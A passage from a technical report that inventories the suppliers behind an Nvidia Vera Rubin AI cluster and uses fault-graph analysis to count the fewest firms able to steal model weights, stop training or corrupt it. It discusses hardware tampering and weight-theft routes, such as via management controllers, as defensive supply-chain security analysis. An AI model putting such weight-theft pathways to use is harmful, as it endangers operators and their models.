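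Missing information should never make a cluster look safer, so an unknown maker should count as the same firm as any other unknown maker of that part, and as a firm already on the list if it could plausibly be one. For example, if a developer splits its fleet evenly between two accelerator designers and neither will name its HBM supplier, stopping the whole fleet through its memory would take one firm if the suppliers are the same and two if they differ. The entry should be "one or two, depending on the HBM maker", and any decision that depends on the number should use one.

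Operators with limited bargaining power should choose their questions based on whether they are assessing the risk of theft or stoppage. For theft, a firm's name is more useful than its exact share, since even a small share can be enough. Stoppage can depend on the size of the share, so it is worth pressing a supplier for that figure, even if they will only give a range.

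## Trace each part to the firms behind it

The next step is to identify the firms that designed, fabricated, packaged and assembled each part on the list. Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks are the best example because the company's supplier announcements from late 2026 mostly concern that generation. The list for a GB300 cluster has the same rows, but some of the firms and their shares differ.

In the table below, the packager is the firm that mounts a finished chip on its base. The final assembler builds the part into the next larger unit, which is a circuit board for a GPU and the GPU's own package for a memory stack. Each cell has one of three marks. Documented (D) means a firm involved has published the fact about its current products. Reported (R) means the fact comes from the press, an analyst or an older company announcement. Unknown (U) means the table's sources don't settle the matter, though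 a longer search or a question to the supplier might.

| Part | Designer | Foundry | Packager | Final assembler | Location of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator (Rubin GPU) | Nvidia (D) | TSMC (D) | TSMC, perhaps with others (D) | Wistron, Foxconn (R) | mostly Taiwan (R) |
| HBM memory dies | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron (D) | the same three (R) | the same three (R) | TSMC, with the GPU (D) | mostly South Korea (R) |
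| HBM base die | the same three (R) | TSMC for SK hynix; Samsung and Micron make their own (R) | the memory maker (R) | TSMC, with the GPU (D) | U |
| NVLink switch chip | Nvidia (D) | U | U | U | U |
| NIC | Nvidia (D) | U | U | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron (R) | U |
| DPU | Nvidia or the operator (R) | U | U | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron (R) | U |
| Network switch chip | Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco or Marvell (R) | U | U | U | U |
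| CPU (Vera) | Nvidia (D) | TSMC (D) | TSMC (D) | Wistron, Foxconn (R) | mostly Taiwan (R) |
| Optical module | Nvidia or others (R) | U | U | U | U |

Of the 45 cells, 11 are documented, 15 reported and 19 unknown. Eighteen of the unknowns are in the five rows for network parts. An outsider can trace the accelerator fairly well but the NICs and switch chips poorly, even though weights pass through both.

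### How much of the cluster Nvidia designs

Chu and colleagues describe six Nvidia chips in the Vera Rubin platform: the GPU, the CPU, the NVLink switch chip, the NIC, the DPU and the network switch chip. Operators can't swap out the first three in a standard rack, so Nvidia designed those three in any cluster of this kind. Whether it also designed the other three depends on the customer.

Amazon has a version of the rack with its own network cards, according to Chu and colleagues, and most large cloud companies replace the DPU. The switches between racks may contain chips from Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco or Marvell. Chu and colleagues expect Meta to build its Vera Rubin networks entirely on Broadcom's Tomahawk chips. Oracle planned to connect its Vera Rubin clusters with Nvidia's switches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung joins Nvidia's NVLink Fusion program to produce custom AI chips*.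 Nvidia may therefore supply anywhere from none to all of a cluster's network switch chips, and only the operator's purchasing records will show how many.

Replacing an Nvidia part can bring in more firms than it removes. *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 2024) gives the example of Amazon, which used its own NICs in the GB200, an earlier Nvidia rack. Nvidia's NICs have a built-in switch that connects them to the CPU, the GPU and the local drives. Without it, Amazon needed separate switch chips from Broadcom or Astera Labs. Those chips handle traffic to and from the GPU, so they need their own row.

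Two of Nvidia's rows also overlap. Chu and colleagues write that the BlueField-4 DPU consists of a die from Nvidia's older Grace CPU and a die from the ConnectX-9 NIC in one package. A compromise of the NIC's design would therefore affect the DPU too. An operator that relies on the DPU to monitor the NICs has a less independent check than the parts list suggests.

### What TSMC makes

Nvidia announced in November 2026 that its Vera Rubin racks and Vera CPUs use TSMC's 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes and its CoWoS packaging technology. Chu and colleagues put the main dies of both the Rubin GPU and the Vera CPU on a 3-nanometre process, which makes TSMC the foundry for every GPU and CPU in a standard rack. The 5-nanometre silicon must be in smaller pieces of those packages or in the network chips, but Nvidia's statement covers the rack as a whole and does not list the process used for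 each chip.

Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists two foundries, TSMC and Samsung, for its whole product range, including gaming graphics cards. Samsung could therefore be making some of the network chips, but it is unlikely to be making the GPUs. When Samsung's foundry joined Nvidia's NVLink Fusion programme in 2025, its role was to manufacture chips that other companies design to plug into Nvidia's racks, and Tom's Hardware noted that the goal was not to move Nvidia's own GPUs to Samsung.

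If a part's maker is unknown but could plausibly be a firm already on the list, the inventory should count it as that firm. TSMC could plausibly make all of the network chips, so they should be listed as TSMC's until Nvidia or the server maker names another manufacturer. Assigning some of them to Samsung would make the cluster look more diverse than anyone has shown it to be.

Most of the fabrication probably happens in Taiwan. According to Wccftech's *Demystifying the AI Chip Supply Chain*, the previous generation of GPUs, Blackwell, is made on a custom version of TSMC's N4 process. Virtually all N4 production was in Taiwan, although TSMC expected its Arizona factories to start contributing. NVIDIA counts more than a million Vera Rubin rack components, which come together in Taiwan from 25 factory sites. These are totals, so an operator needs the lot record to find out which factory made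 a particular GPU.

### How a foundry reaches into the memory

An HBM stack consists of memory dies, which store the data, on top of a base die, which connects the stack to the GPU. Everything the GPU reads from or writes to the stack passes through the base die. In earlier generations, the memory makers generally produced both kinds of die. HBM4 moved some base dies to the manufacturing processes that foundries use for processors, so the memory maker may not be the firm that makes them.

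Who makes the HBM4 base die depends on the memory supplier. SK hynix announced in April 2024 that it would use TSMC's process for its base die. Samsung makes its own at its foundry business, which is part of the same company as its memory business. Micron makes its own in-house and has said that TSMC will make the one for HBM4E, the next version. The table marks the base die's designer, foundry and packager as reported because these company statements describe plans and product lines, and none ties a particular stack to a particular factory.

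If they hold for the stacks now shipping, TSMC makes the base die in every SK hynix stack in the cluster, so its share of the base dies is about as large as SK hynix's share of the stacks. An operator might have thought memory was the one component TSMC had no part in.

TSMC also has access to the memory through CoWoS packaging, whether or not it made the base die. CoWoS joins the GPU's dies to the HBM stacks around them, so the firm that does it physically handles every stack, whichever firm made it. For the GPUs that TSMC packages, that includes memory from Samsung and Micron as well as SK hynix. Handling a finished stack gives a firm less opportunity to tamper with it than fabricating the base die, which all the stack's data passes through, so the two kinds of access deserve separate entries.

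### Who supplies the memory, and in what shares

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, confirmed in his 2026 Taipei keynote that Vera Rubin would use HBM from SK hynix, Samsung and Micron. The Korea Herald reported industry estimates that SK hynix had 60 to 70 percent of Nvidia's HBM4 supply for the Rubin launch, Samsung had 25 to 30 percent, and Micron had a supplementary share, which works out to between almost nothing and 15 percent.

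Analysts had disagreed about Micron, and in February Chu and colleagues thought it was effectively out of contention for Rubin's memory. Huang's confirmation is more recent and comes from the buyer, so Micron belongs on the list, though he did not say how much it would supply. The mix of stack heights may still be changing. In August, Wang (2026) reported in *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight* that Nvidia had asked Samsung and SK hynix for a larger share of eight-layer stacks. Samsung's first HBM4 stacks had twelve layers. An eight-layer stack of the same dies would hold 24 gigabytes instead of 36, so the inventory should record each stack's height as well as its maker.

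A maker's share of the stacks can differ from the share of GPUs that contain its stacks, because each Rubin GPU has eight stacks and Nvidia may put stacks from different makers in one package. The published estimates don't show whether it does. The table below gives both extremes, first with one maker per package and then with makers mixed entirely at random.

| Memory maker | Share of HBM4 stacks | GPUs affected if each uses one maker | GPUs affected if stacks mix at random |
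|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 60–70% | 60–70% | over 99.9% |
| Samsung | 25–30% | 25–30% | 90–94% |
| Micron | up to 15% | up to 15% | up to 73% |

The last column is calculated from the chance that all eight stacks come from other makers. At a 25 percent share, that chance is 0.75^8, or 10 percent, so Samsung would have a stack in the other 90 percent of GPUs. A GPU that loses one stack may not be able to continue its part of the training run. Mixing makers inside a package would therefore make the GPU an any-one system for stoppage, because any of up to three memory firms could disable it. If each package used only one maker's stacks, each firm could disable only the GPUs that contain its memory.

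### What partial coverage means for a rack

The same problem arises at the rack level. Suppose each GPU uses memory from a single maker and GPUs reach the racks in random order. Samsung, with a 27.5 percent share, would have supplied the memory for about 20 of the 72 GPUs in an average rack, spread over about 13 of its 18 compute trays. Micron, with 7.5 percent, would have supplied it for five or six GPUs in about five trays, and about one rack in 270 would have no Micron memory.

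Operators keep some hardware in reserve. Patel, Chu and Nishball wrote in 2024 that Nvidia recommended holding back at least one compute tray per rack, so that GPUs could go offline for maintenance. One tray would not make up for losing the GPUs with Micron memory in an average rack, let alone those with Samsung memory. If GPUs were distributed randomly across racks, a memory maker that supplied a small fraction of the cluster could therefore disrupt nearly every rack. The operator might recover by regrouping the healthy GPUs, but this would take several days of work and the cluster would run somewhat slower.

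The result is very different if GPUs arrive in batches. A factory working through one supplier's delivery could fill whole racks with Samsung memory and others with SK hynix memory. Samsung's memory would then be in only 25 to 30 percent of the racks, so it could stop little more than a quarter of the cluster, even though its share of the stacks would be the same as in a mixed delivery. Real deliveries probably fall in between. An operator can find out by asking for the HBM maker of each GPU by serial number, which is more useful than a percentage for the whole order.

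The distribution matters less for theft. A random 1 percent of a large cluster's GPUs will usually include every fragment of the model, so any of the three memory makers whose memory is in more than a few percent of them has enough coverage, though it would still need a way to get the data out.

The CPU's memory also holds weights, because checkpoints pass through it. Chu and colleagues write that Nvidia buys this memory itself for Vera Rubin, as replaceable modules. Nvidia's annual report lists the same three memory suppliers for the whole company. A firm could supply little of the HBM but much of the CPU memory, so the two need separate rows.

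### Packaging, substrates and testing

According to Patel, Chu and Nishball, only TSMC could package the main Blackwell GPUs at first, though Amkor, SPIL and Samsung could package a simpler version. Problems with the new package, which the analysts traced to both TSMC's process and Nvidia's design, held back production of the entire generation for months. This was an accident, not an attack, but it shows how far a fault in packaging can spread when every unit goes through one firm.

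Nvidia has since paid to add firms to the list. Trend's *NVIDIA expands manufacturing with Amkor, Foxconn, Kinsus, Samsung, SPIL, TSMC* (2026) reports that Nvidia has committed nearly $3 billion to Amkor for factories in Arizona and South Korea. According to Nvidia, Amkor aims to more than quadruple its capacity for interposers, the thin layers of wiring that connect the GPU to its memory, by the end of 2028. SPIL, a Taiwanese packaging firm, is adding lines to make interposers and to assemble and test packages. According to Trend, all of SPIL's added capacity should be available in mid-2029.

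These agreements mostly cover packages that don't exist yet. A cluster delivered in late 2026 depends on the packaging lines that were running then. Nvidia described the Amkor and SPIL expansions as serving its current platforms too, so either firm may already handle some Rubin GPUs, though the number is unknown. TSMC's coverage as a packager is therefore "all or most", compared with "all" as the foundry.

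A package also needs a substrate, the small, dense circuit board underneath it that carries power and signals to the larger board. Here the list of firms is longer:

| Substrate maker | Where the expansion is | When the added capacity arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Ibiden | Japan | from early 2028 |
| Unimicron | Taiwan | from the second quarter of 2027 to mid-2028 |
| Kinsus | Taiwan | production from late 2027, with full capacity targeted for the third quarter of 2028 |
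| Samsung Electro-Mechanics | South Korea | existing lines now, new factories later |

The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds Samsung Electro-Mechanics to substrate supply chain* (2026) reported that Samsung Electro-Mechanics would begin supplying substrates to Nvidia in 2026 under a multi-year agreement. Trend adds that these substrates are for both computing and high-speed networking products, which is one of the few public links between a named supplier and Nvidia's network chips. No source gives the four makers' shares. A substrate has no processor and stores no weights, so the main risk from its maker is stoppage, since a shared flaw could shorten the life of many GPUs at once.

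Nvidia is also paying for more testing. Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, lists testing among the stages where the company is committing billions to expand capacity through 2028. Nvidia's October announcement included a $1.1 billion advance to the Taiwanese firm King Yuan Electronics (KYEC) for new test facilities in the United States, which should reach high volume in April 2027. The announcement gave no figure for KYEC's share of the testing, and SPIL is also adding test lines, so KYEC's coverage is listed as unknown. A test house handles the chips and decides which are fit to ship, though it does not fabricate them.

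### Boards, trays and racks

Nvidia tells its investors that contractors assemble, test and package its products and help procure components for its boards and systems. Its annual report lists the risk that suppliers, or their suppliers, might change a product without Nvidia having qualified the change. Nvidia may therefore not know about every substitution, and an operator that traces a part only as far as Nvidia may not have found every firm behind it.

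For Vera Rubin, Chu and colleagues name Wistron and Foxconn as the main suppliers of the circuit boards that hold the GPUs and CPUs. Only Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron can assemble the compute trays on automated lines. Smaller server makers either get their trays from one of those three or assemble them by hand. Tray assembly is more concentrated than in the Blackwell generation, when many more firms bought boards from Nvidia and built trays around them. Various server makers, which may include Foxconn and Quanta, install the finished trays in racks.

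No public source divides the boards or trays among these firms. Outsiders can say only that Foxconn and Wistron each handled some of the accelerators and together handled most of them. An operator knows more, at least about the last stage, because it has a contract with whoever delivered its racks. If one company assembled all of them, its coverage in that cluster is 100 percent, even though its share of Nvidia's worldwide output may be small. A large cloud company that buys from four rack builders can calculate the exact coverage of each from its delivery records.

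Foxconn can appear at the board, tray and rack stages of the same machine, so counting it three times would overstate the number of firms. Trend describes a manufacturing network across Asia, North America and Europe, so the entry should also name the site.

### Optical modules and cables

The optical modules are the least traceable parts in the table. Nvidia sells modules under its own LinkX brand, but Chu and colleagues mention cheaper generic equivalents, so a module may or may not carry Nvidia's name. The annual report lists Fabrinet among the contractors that assemble, test and package Nvidia's products. Fabrinet is best known for optical equipment and is a reasonable candidate for the LinkX modules, but the report does not list which products it handles. Each module also contains chips and lasers, which have their own makers.

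Some clusters will have far fewer optical modules. Chu and colleagues expect Meta to use copper cables with built-in signal-boosting chips between the NICs and the first layer of switches, and xAI to use them throughout most of its network. They think Credo in particular could gain pricing power from this. An operator that chose such cables would remove some optical suppliers from its list but add a firm whose chips are on the same data path.

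SPIL makes the optical engines that go inside the package in switches with built-in optics. Nvidia said that SPIL aimed to increase its capacity for these engines fifteenfold by mid-2027 and to double it again by the end of 2028. SPIL already packages chips for Nvidia, so as operators adopt these switches, it could appear in both the accelerator row and the network switch row of one cluster.

Inside the rack, NVLink traffic runs over copper. *GB200 Hardware Architecture* (Patel, Chu and Tseng, 2024) counts 5,184 cables in a GB200 rack and lists Amphenol as the main initial supplier, with two others behind it. Plain cables have no chips, so they rank low as a risk for theft or corruption, but every GPU needs them.

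### Dependencies shared by many rows

Three further dependencies span several parts in the table. The chip designers mostly use design software from the same three firms, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. Only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest layers of leading processors and of much of the newest memory. Aspeed supplies the management controller on the BlueField-4 module, and its chips are common in other servers, so operators that replace Nvidia's module may still depend on Aspeed.

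Suppliers of software or machines would probably have coverage figures close to 100 percent in many clusters, but they are a step removed from the chips. An attacker who compromised ASML, for instance, would still have to find a way to make a useful change to a chip that ASML neither designs nor handles. These firms belong in the inventory as shared dependencies, with a note that nobody has published a convincing estimate of how much control they have over the finished part.

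### Reading down the columns

Nvidia and TSMC are usually expected to be the only two firms that appear nearly everywhere. The coverage figures mostly support this for processor design and fabrication. KYEC could be a third, but its share of the testing is unknown. In the table below, a range with "or" covers two cases, unmixed and mixed memory.

| Firm and role | Accelerators | HBM stacks | NVLink switch chips | NICs |
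|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, designer | all | none | all | all, unless the operator uses its own |
| TSMC, foundry | all | base dies in 60–70% | unknown, assume all | unknown, assume all |
| TSMC, packager | all or most | all or most, by handling | unknown | unknown |
| KYEC, test house | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| SK hynix, memory | 60–70% or nearly all | 60–70% | none | none |
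| Samsung, memory | 25–30% or 90–94% | 25–30% | none | none |
| Micron, memory | up to 15% or up to 73% | up to 15% | none | none |
| Foxconn, boards and trays | some | some, by handling | unknown | some |
| Wistron, boards and trays | some | some, by handling | unknown | some |

Nvidia's entry under HBM is "none" because the entry covers only design, and the memory makers design the stacks. But Nvidia sets the requirements for the stacks and writes the firmware of the GPU that uses them, so "none" would be misleading in a count of who can read what the memory holds.

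TSMC's entries vary most in the quality of their evidence. Nvidia has documented that TSMC makes the GPUs and CPUs. The claim about base dies depends on a 2024 SK hynix announcement and a press estimate of market share, so it could be wrong in two places. For the NVLink switch chips and NICs, "assume all" is a rule for cautious counting, not a finding. Readers who see "TSMC makes everything" in another analysis should check whether the claim is documented, inferred or assumed.

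If KYEC turned out to test most of Nvidia's chips, it would have almost as wide a reach as Nvidia and TSMC, but much less influence over what the chips do. Whether it belongs beside them depends on the threat being considered. KYEC clearly matters as a possible source of bad parts that reach the cluster, but to steal weights it would need far more than the ability to pass or fail a chip.

The table counts only Samsung's memory, because that is its only role with a published share. Samsung also makes the base dies for its HBM, and the annual report lists it as a foundry. The Korea Times describes Samsung Electro-Mechanics, the new substrate supplier, as the components unit of Samsung Electronics.

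### Checking names and dates

Several of these firms go by more than one name, a problem raised in CISA's framework. Nvidia's annual report uses the name Hon Hai for the company that trades as Foxconn. Nvidia calls the same substrate maker UMTC in one announcement and Unimicron in another. Patel, Chu and Nishball call SPIL "ASE SPIL" because it belongs to the packaging group ASE. Anyone merging two supplier lists should first match the companies by legal name and owner.

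The dates of the sources matter just as much. Nvidia's annual report covers a financial year that ended in January 2026, before volume shipments of Vera Rubin began in the third quarter. The HBM estimates describe the launch. Most of the October and November agreements concern factories that will open in 2027 or later. A developer with both GB300 and Vera Rubin clusters needs a version of the table for each, because GB300 uses an earlier kind of HBM, for which the shares may differ.

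For each part, the outside sources generally name the firms that Nvidia deals with, and for HBM alone they estimate the shares, but they do not connect a supplier to a serial number. An operator that wants to replace the "some" and "unknown" entries should begin by identifying the maker of each GPU's memory, the foundry for the NICs and NVLink switch chips, and the packager of each GPU lot. Nvidia could identify all three from its own production records.

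## Find the smallest set of firms that would be enough

The count depends on how firms could combine, which a table of firms and their coverage leaves out. A company that designed every accelerator in the cluster might steal the weights without help, while a memory maker might need a partner whose parts can send data out of the building. An analyst can find the smallest sufficient set, the fewest actors who could together achieve a given goal, by using a fault graph. This is a diagram of which failures together cause a larger one.

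### How a fault graph works

Engineers at Bell Labs introduced fault trees in the 1960s to analyse a ballistic missile, according to *Fault Tree Analysis* (Ruijters and Stoelinga, 2015), a survey of more than 150 papers. The analyst puts the event to be avoided at the top and its possible causes underneath, connected by gates. An OR gate behaves like an any-one system and an AND gate like an all-of system. A voting gate fails only if some minimum number of its inputs do, such as two out of three.

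Ruijters and Stoelinga use the example of a computer with one bus (the channel that connects its parts), one power supply, two processors and three memory units. It can run on one processor and two memory units. It stops if the bus, the power supply, both processors or any two memory units fail. The power supply appears twice in the diagram, once under each processor, but both entries stand for the same event. The same applies to a firm that makes several parts. If an attacker corrupts TSMC, every entry with TSMC's name on it fails at once.

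NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) contrasts this with a "parts count", which assumes that any single failure makes the whole system fail. NASA calls that the simplest and most pessimistic assumption. In its example of two redundant amplifiers, counting only the failures that could disable the pair lowered the estimated failure probability by a factor of ten. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes something close to the parts-count view of AI chips. It calls for confidence that none of the many firms in the supply chain, including Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel, has introduced a vulnerability. That standard is reasonable for a data center that rival states must both trust, but it doesn't identify which of those firms could do the most harm alone.

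To draw the graph for a cluster, the analyst puts the completed claim sentence at the top, with its goal, extent and duration. The next level lists what the attack requires, and the level below that lists, for each requirement, the firms with enough coverage to meet it. Firms that have enough coverage only when combined go under an AND gate. For example, a GB300 rack drops below full power when 48% of its power supplies fail, so a maker with 60% would have its own entry, while two makers with 30% each would share an AND gate.

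### A cluster with five suppliers

Suppose a small cluster has five suppliers. Firm A designs all the accelerators. B and C each make half of the power supplies, and either half can run the cluster. D and E each make the switches for one of two separate networks, and either network is enough. An attacker wants to stop the cluster for a week.

The top of the graph is an OR gate with three inputs: A is corrupt, both B and C are corrupt, or both D and E are corrupt. The analyst works up from the bottom, pooling the sets of firms from all the inputs at each OR gate. At each AND gate, the analyst merges one set from each input, in every possible combination.

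Five firms can form 31 groups, and 23 of those could stop this cluster. Sixteen of the 23 include A, and most of the 23 contain firms that the attack doesn't need. Ruijters and Stoelinga point out that in a standard fault tree, adding failures to a set that already causes the top event (here, the cluster stopping) can't prevent it. The analyst can therefore delete every group that contains a smaller sufficient group, and this loses no information. That leaves {A}, {B, C} and {D, E}.

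Three numbers describe the result: the size of the smallest sufficient set, the number of firms that would each be enough alone (called solo firms in this section), and the least total effort needed to corrupt a sufficient set. The third is included because some firms are harder to corrupt than others. Suppose corrupting A, a large chip designer with strong security, takes 10 units of effort, while B takes 2, C takes 3, and D and E take 4 each. The set that takes the least effort is then {B, C}, at 5 units, even though {A} is smaller.

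The table compares the original cluster with two changes that the operator might make.

| Cluster | Smallest set | Solo firms | Cheapest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 firm | A | B and C, 5 units |
| Operator drops C and E to save money | 1 firm | A, B and D | B, 2 units |
| Operator adds a second accelerator designer, and either half of the accelerators can carry on alone | 2 firms | none | B and C, 5 units |

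The smallest set is the same size in the first two rows, even though dropping C and E tripled the number of solo firms and cut the effort of the easiest attack by more than half. Adding a second accelerator designer doubles the smallest set but doesn't make an attack through the power supplies any harder. A published count should therefore give the size of the smallest set, the number of solo firms and the effort of the easiest attack. The effort figure is the weakest because the scores behind it are judgements, and adding them up assumes that an attacker gains nothing at one firm that helps at the next.

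### Where the method comes from

*Heading Off Correlated Failures through Independence-as-a-Service* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2014) applies this kind of analysis to cloud computing. Its system, INDaaS, checks whether the backups behind a cloud service share hidden dependencies before anything fails. INDaaS collects the network equipment, hardware and software that each copy of a service relies on, builds a fault graph from them, and lists the risk groups, which are sets of components whose joint failure would take the service down. A minimal risk group, also called a minimal cut set, is one that would no longer be a risk group if any component were removed from it.

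Zhai describes three trials in his thesis. In one, he modelled a real data center's network and looked for two racks to hold copies of a service. Only 27 of the 190 possible pairs shared no unexpected equipment, so an operator choosing at random would have had a 14% chance of picking such a pair. In another, he built a small cloud of four servers and ran a storage service on two virtual machines for safety, but the cloud's placement software put both on the same server.

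The remaining trial compared four storage programs, each assigned to a different cloud provider. The two most similar programs shared about half of their combined software packages, and the two least similar shared about 14%. The providers could compute this overlap with a cryptographic protocol that kept their lists private. Accelerator designers who won't name their suppliers might agree to something similar. But a low overlap could be misleading, because two designers with a hundred suppliers each might share only the foundry. The protocol also relies on each participant submitting a full list.

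### Why a count of firms can be exact

INDaaS can search a graph in two ways. The exact search finds every minimal risk group, but the problem is NP-hard, so the worst-case running time of every known method rises very steeply as the graph grows. The other way is random sampling, which runs for many thousands or millions of rounds. In each round, the software flips a coin for every component to decide whether it has failed, checks whether the service would go down and, if so, records the failed components.

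On a simulated network of 4,176 devices, sampling found 92% of the minimal risk groups in 90 minutes, while the exact search took 1,046 minutes. Zhai reports that INDaaS found about 90% of the relevant dependencies within three hours on the largest network, which had 27,648 servers and 2,880 switches. Zhai and colleagues put the exact search at about 40 hours for a network of that size.

Missing a tenth of the groups may be acceptable to an operator looking for weak spots to fix, but it is a serious problem when counting trusted firms, because the missing tenth could include the only firm that would be enough on its own.

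Counting firms is a much smaller problem. The suppliers traced in the last section come to about twenty, including entries for an unnamed power supply maker and rack integrator. Twenty firms can form 2^20 groups, or 1,048,576, including the empty one. Checking each group takes a few dozen gate evaluations, so an ordinary laptop can check them all quickly. The number of accelerators, which may be 100,000, doesn't affect the size of the search, because a corrupt designer would affect all of its accelerators alike.

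Each extra firm doubles the number of possible groups, so forty firms form about a trillion. The analyst can avoid most of this work by checking the smallest groups first. Twenty firms form only 1,350 groups of up to three, and forty form 10,700. If none of these groups is enough, the count is at least four.

An analyst who wanted to count factories or maintenance crews instead of firms might have thousands of entries, which newer software could handle. *Check before You Change*, by Zhai, Chen and colleagues, turns the fault graph into a logical formula and gives it to a solver that looks for the way to make the formula true with the lowest total weight. This suits the problem well, since the analyst can set each actor's weight to the effort needed to corrupt it. The software also reuses earlier results, so after an update it has to examine only the parts that changed. It audited a service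 with 1,183,360 components within eight minutes.

### A similar count for blockchains

Cryptocurrency researchers have a better-known version of this number. A blockchain is a ledger that many parties maintain together so that none of them controls it. In *Quantifying Decentralization*, Srinivasan and Lee proposed measuring how well this works with the minimum Nakamoto coefficient, named after Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor. They listed a blockchain's essential subsystems, such as its miners, developers, exchanges and software, and found the fewest entities that together held 51% of each. The lowest of these numbers is the score for the whole system. The University of Edinburgh's *Consensus Layer* page uses a simpler version that covers only mining or staking power.

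Srinivasan and Lee scored both Bitcoin and Ethereum at 1 in 2017, because most of the computers on each network ran the same program. They also showed how much the score depends on what the analyst includes. If Ethereum's "founder and spokesman" counts as an essential subsystem, its score is 1 whatever the miners do. Counting countries instead of companies also gave Bitcoin a score of 1, because a crackdown by China would have affected more than half of its mining.

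Both lessons apply to clusters. Leaving the management controllers out of the parts list will change the answer, and counting governments instead of firms may give a lower number.

The 51% threshold doesn't apply to weight theft, because a thief needs well under 1% of the accelerators if they are in the right racks. Srinivasan and Lee do allow a different threshold for each subsystem. The bigger mismatch is that they assume a system falls if any one of its essential subsystems does, so their formula has no AND gate between subsystems. Stealing weights from a cluster requires both reading them and getting them out. If one firm is enough for each step, adding the counts gives two, but the right answer is one if the same firm can do both.

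Soon after the score appeared, Harding criticised it in *Against the Minimum Majority Measure*. He wrote that much of the score's data is self-reported, and that miners or developers can give false names. He also noted that a minority of miners can attack the ledger if they are willing to pay for it, and that some of the subsystems have little to do with Bitcoin's security. Counts of chip suppliers have similar problems. Suppliers hide names behind contracts or use several names, a firm with a small share may still be enough, and some parts on the list can't do much harm. The four tests for each part address the problem of harmless parts, but nothing yet fully addresses the problem of hidden or multiple names.

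### Could the foundry act without the designer?

In a single-vendor cluster, one firm, here Nvidia, designs the accelerators, NICs and switch chips. The cluster consists of standard Vera Rubin racks with unencrypted internal networks, connected by Nvidia's own switches. TSMC makes the GPUs and CPUs, and under the cautious rule for unknown makers it also counts as the maker of the network chips. The most disputable part of the graph is whether TSMC could achieve a goal without Nvidia's help. If it could, TSMC gets its own entry under an OR gate. Otherwise, TSMC and Nvidia go together under an AND gate.

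A foundry would probably need help. Nvidia knows what each block of the chip does, while TSMC receives a finished layout and would have to work out which of the billions of transistors to change, before much of the software that will run on the chip exists. Nvidia also arranges testing of the finished chips and can issue new firmware long after TSMC has made them. An attacker could steal the missing knowledge from Nvidia, but that would mean penetrating two firms, although reading a firm's documents is easier than altering its products unnoticed.

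Researchers who study hardware security commonly treat the foundry as the adversary. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) assumes that a foundry or a supplier of circuit blocks tampers with a chip that its designer tests before sale, and it cites earlier work with the same assumption. This shows that specialists take the threat seriously, but not that any foundry has tampered with a chip as complex as a current GPU. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey from the same year which concluded that no single check at the design or fabrication stage gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Operators also can't patch such changes after they install the chips.

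The smallest set of firms probably depends on the attacker's goal. Stopping a cluster takes the least knowledge, since a foundry can shorten the chips' lives by running its process badly, without understanding how the chips work. Making a model worse also seems feasible without the designer, because the errors don't have to be of any particular kind. Planting a chosen behaviour in a model would take much more knowledge of the training software. Theft is the hardest case to judge, because the altered chip would have to find the weights and also get them through a network that the operator controls.

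For an OC5 attacker, it is safer to assume that TSMC can act alone for all three goals. Zhai makes the general point that replacing an AND gate with an OR gate may overstate the chance of failure but can never understate it. An analyst who thinks the assumption is too pessimistic should publish results with and without it.

Nvidia's own checks can't protect against Nvidia. Many processors can produce an attestation, a signed statement that the chip is genuine and is running approved code. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that the technical design can't rule out a manufacturer colluding with a spy agency to issue valid attestations for a compromised system, though such an adversary could not necessarily read what was already running on a genuine chip. Attestation from the designer therefore doesn't add a second actor to the count, though the designer's tests do make it harder for a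 dishonest foundry to cheat.

A second actor has to come from outside. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that two rival groups of countries could each supply overlapping security components for the same chip, so that each component would block a backdoor in the other. An attacker would then need both groups to collude, which makes this a deliberate AND gate. No commercial accelerator in this cluster has this arrangement.

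### Theft from the single-vendor cluster

For theft, the top of the graph is an AND gate, because the attacker must both read one complete copy of the weights and get it out of the cluster. Suppose first that the foundry needs the designer. The firms that could read a full copy are Nvidia and the three memory makers, provided Micron supplies more than a few percent of the stacks. The firms that could get it out are Nvidia and Aspeed, through Aspeed's management controllers.

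Combining four firms with two gives eight sets:

- Nvidia alone, which meets both requirements
- Nvidia with SK hynix, Samsung, Micron or Aspeed, which the analyst deletes because Nvidia is enough without them
- Aspeed with SK hynix, Samsung or Micron

The smallest set has one member, Nvidia, the only firm that would be enough on its own. The three pairs with Aspeed are doubtful. Each pair includes a firm whose parts hold the weights and a firm whose parts can send data out, but weights don't normally reach the management controller, and the graph doesn't show that the two parts could be made to work together. The pairs should stay on the list with that caveat. They would change which set is easiest to corrupt only if corrupting both firms in a pair were easier than corrupting Nvidia.

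If TSMC can act alone, it joins both lists because it makes the GPUs. The analyst then has fifteen combinations, which reduce to Nvidia, TSMC and the same three pairs. The smallest set still has one member, but now either Nvidia or TSMC would be enough alone.

An independent check on outgoing data would change the result more than any argument about foundries. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would sit on every link between a data center and the outside world, record a cryptographic fingerprint of all traffic, and remove places in the network protocols where someone could hide data. They designed it to let rival states verify agreements without relying on any processor that both sides have to trust. If the operator installed such a device and its makers weren't already on the list, a thief might have to corrupt one of them as well as Nvidia.

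But a fingerprint shows only afterwards that data left. A device that also blocked unexpected traffic, or the physical cap on bandwidth in the draft SL5 standard, would be a better second requirement. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design but not a working device, and the design assumes someone monitors the building to make sure no data takes another route.

### Corruption and stoppage

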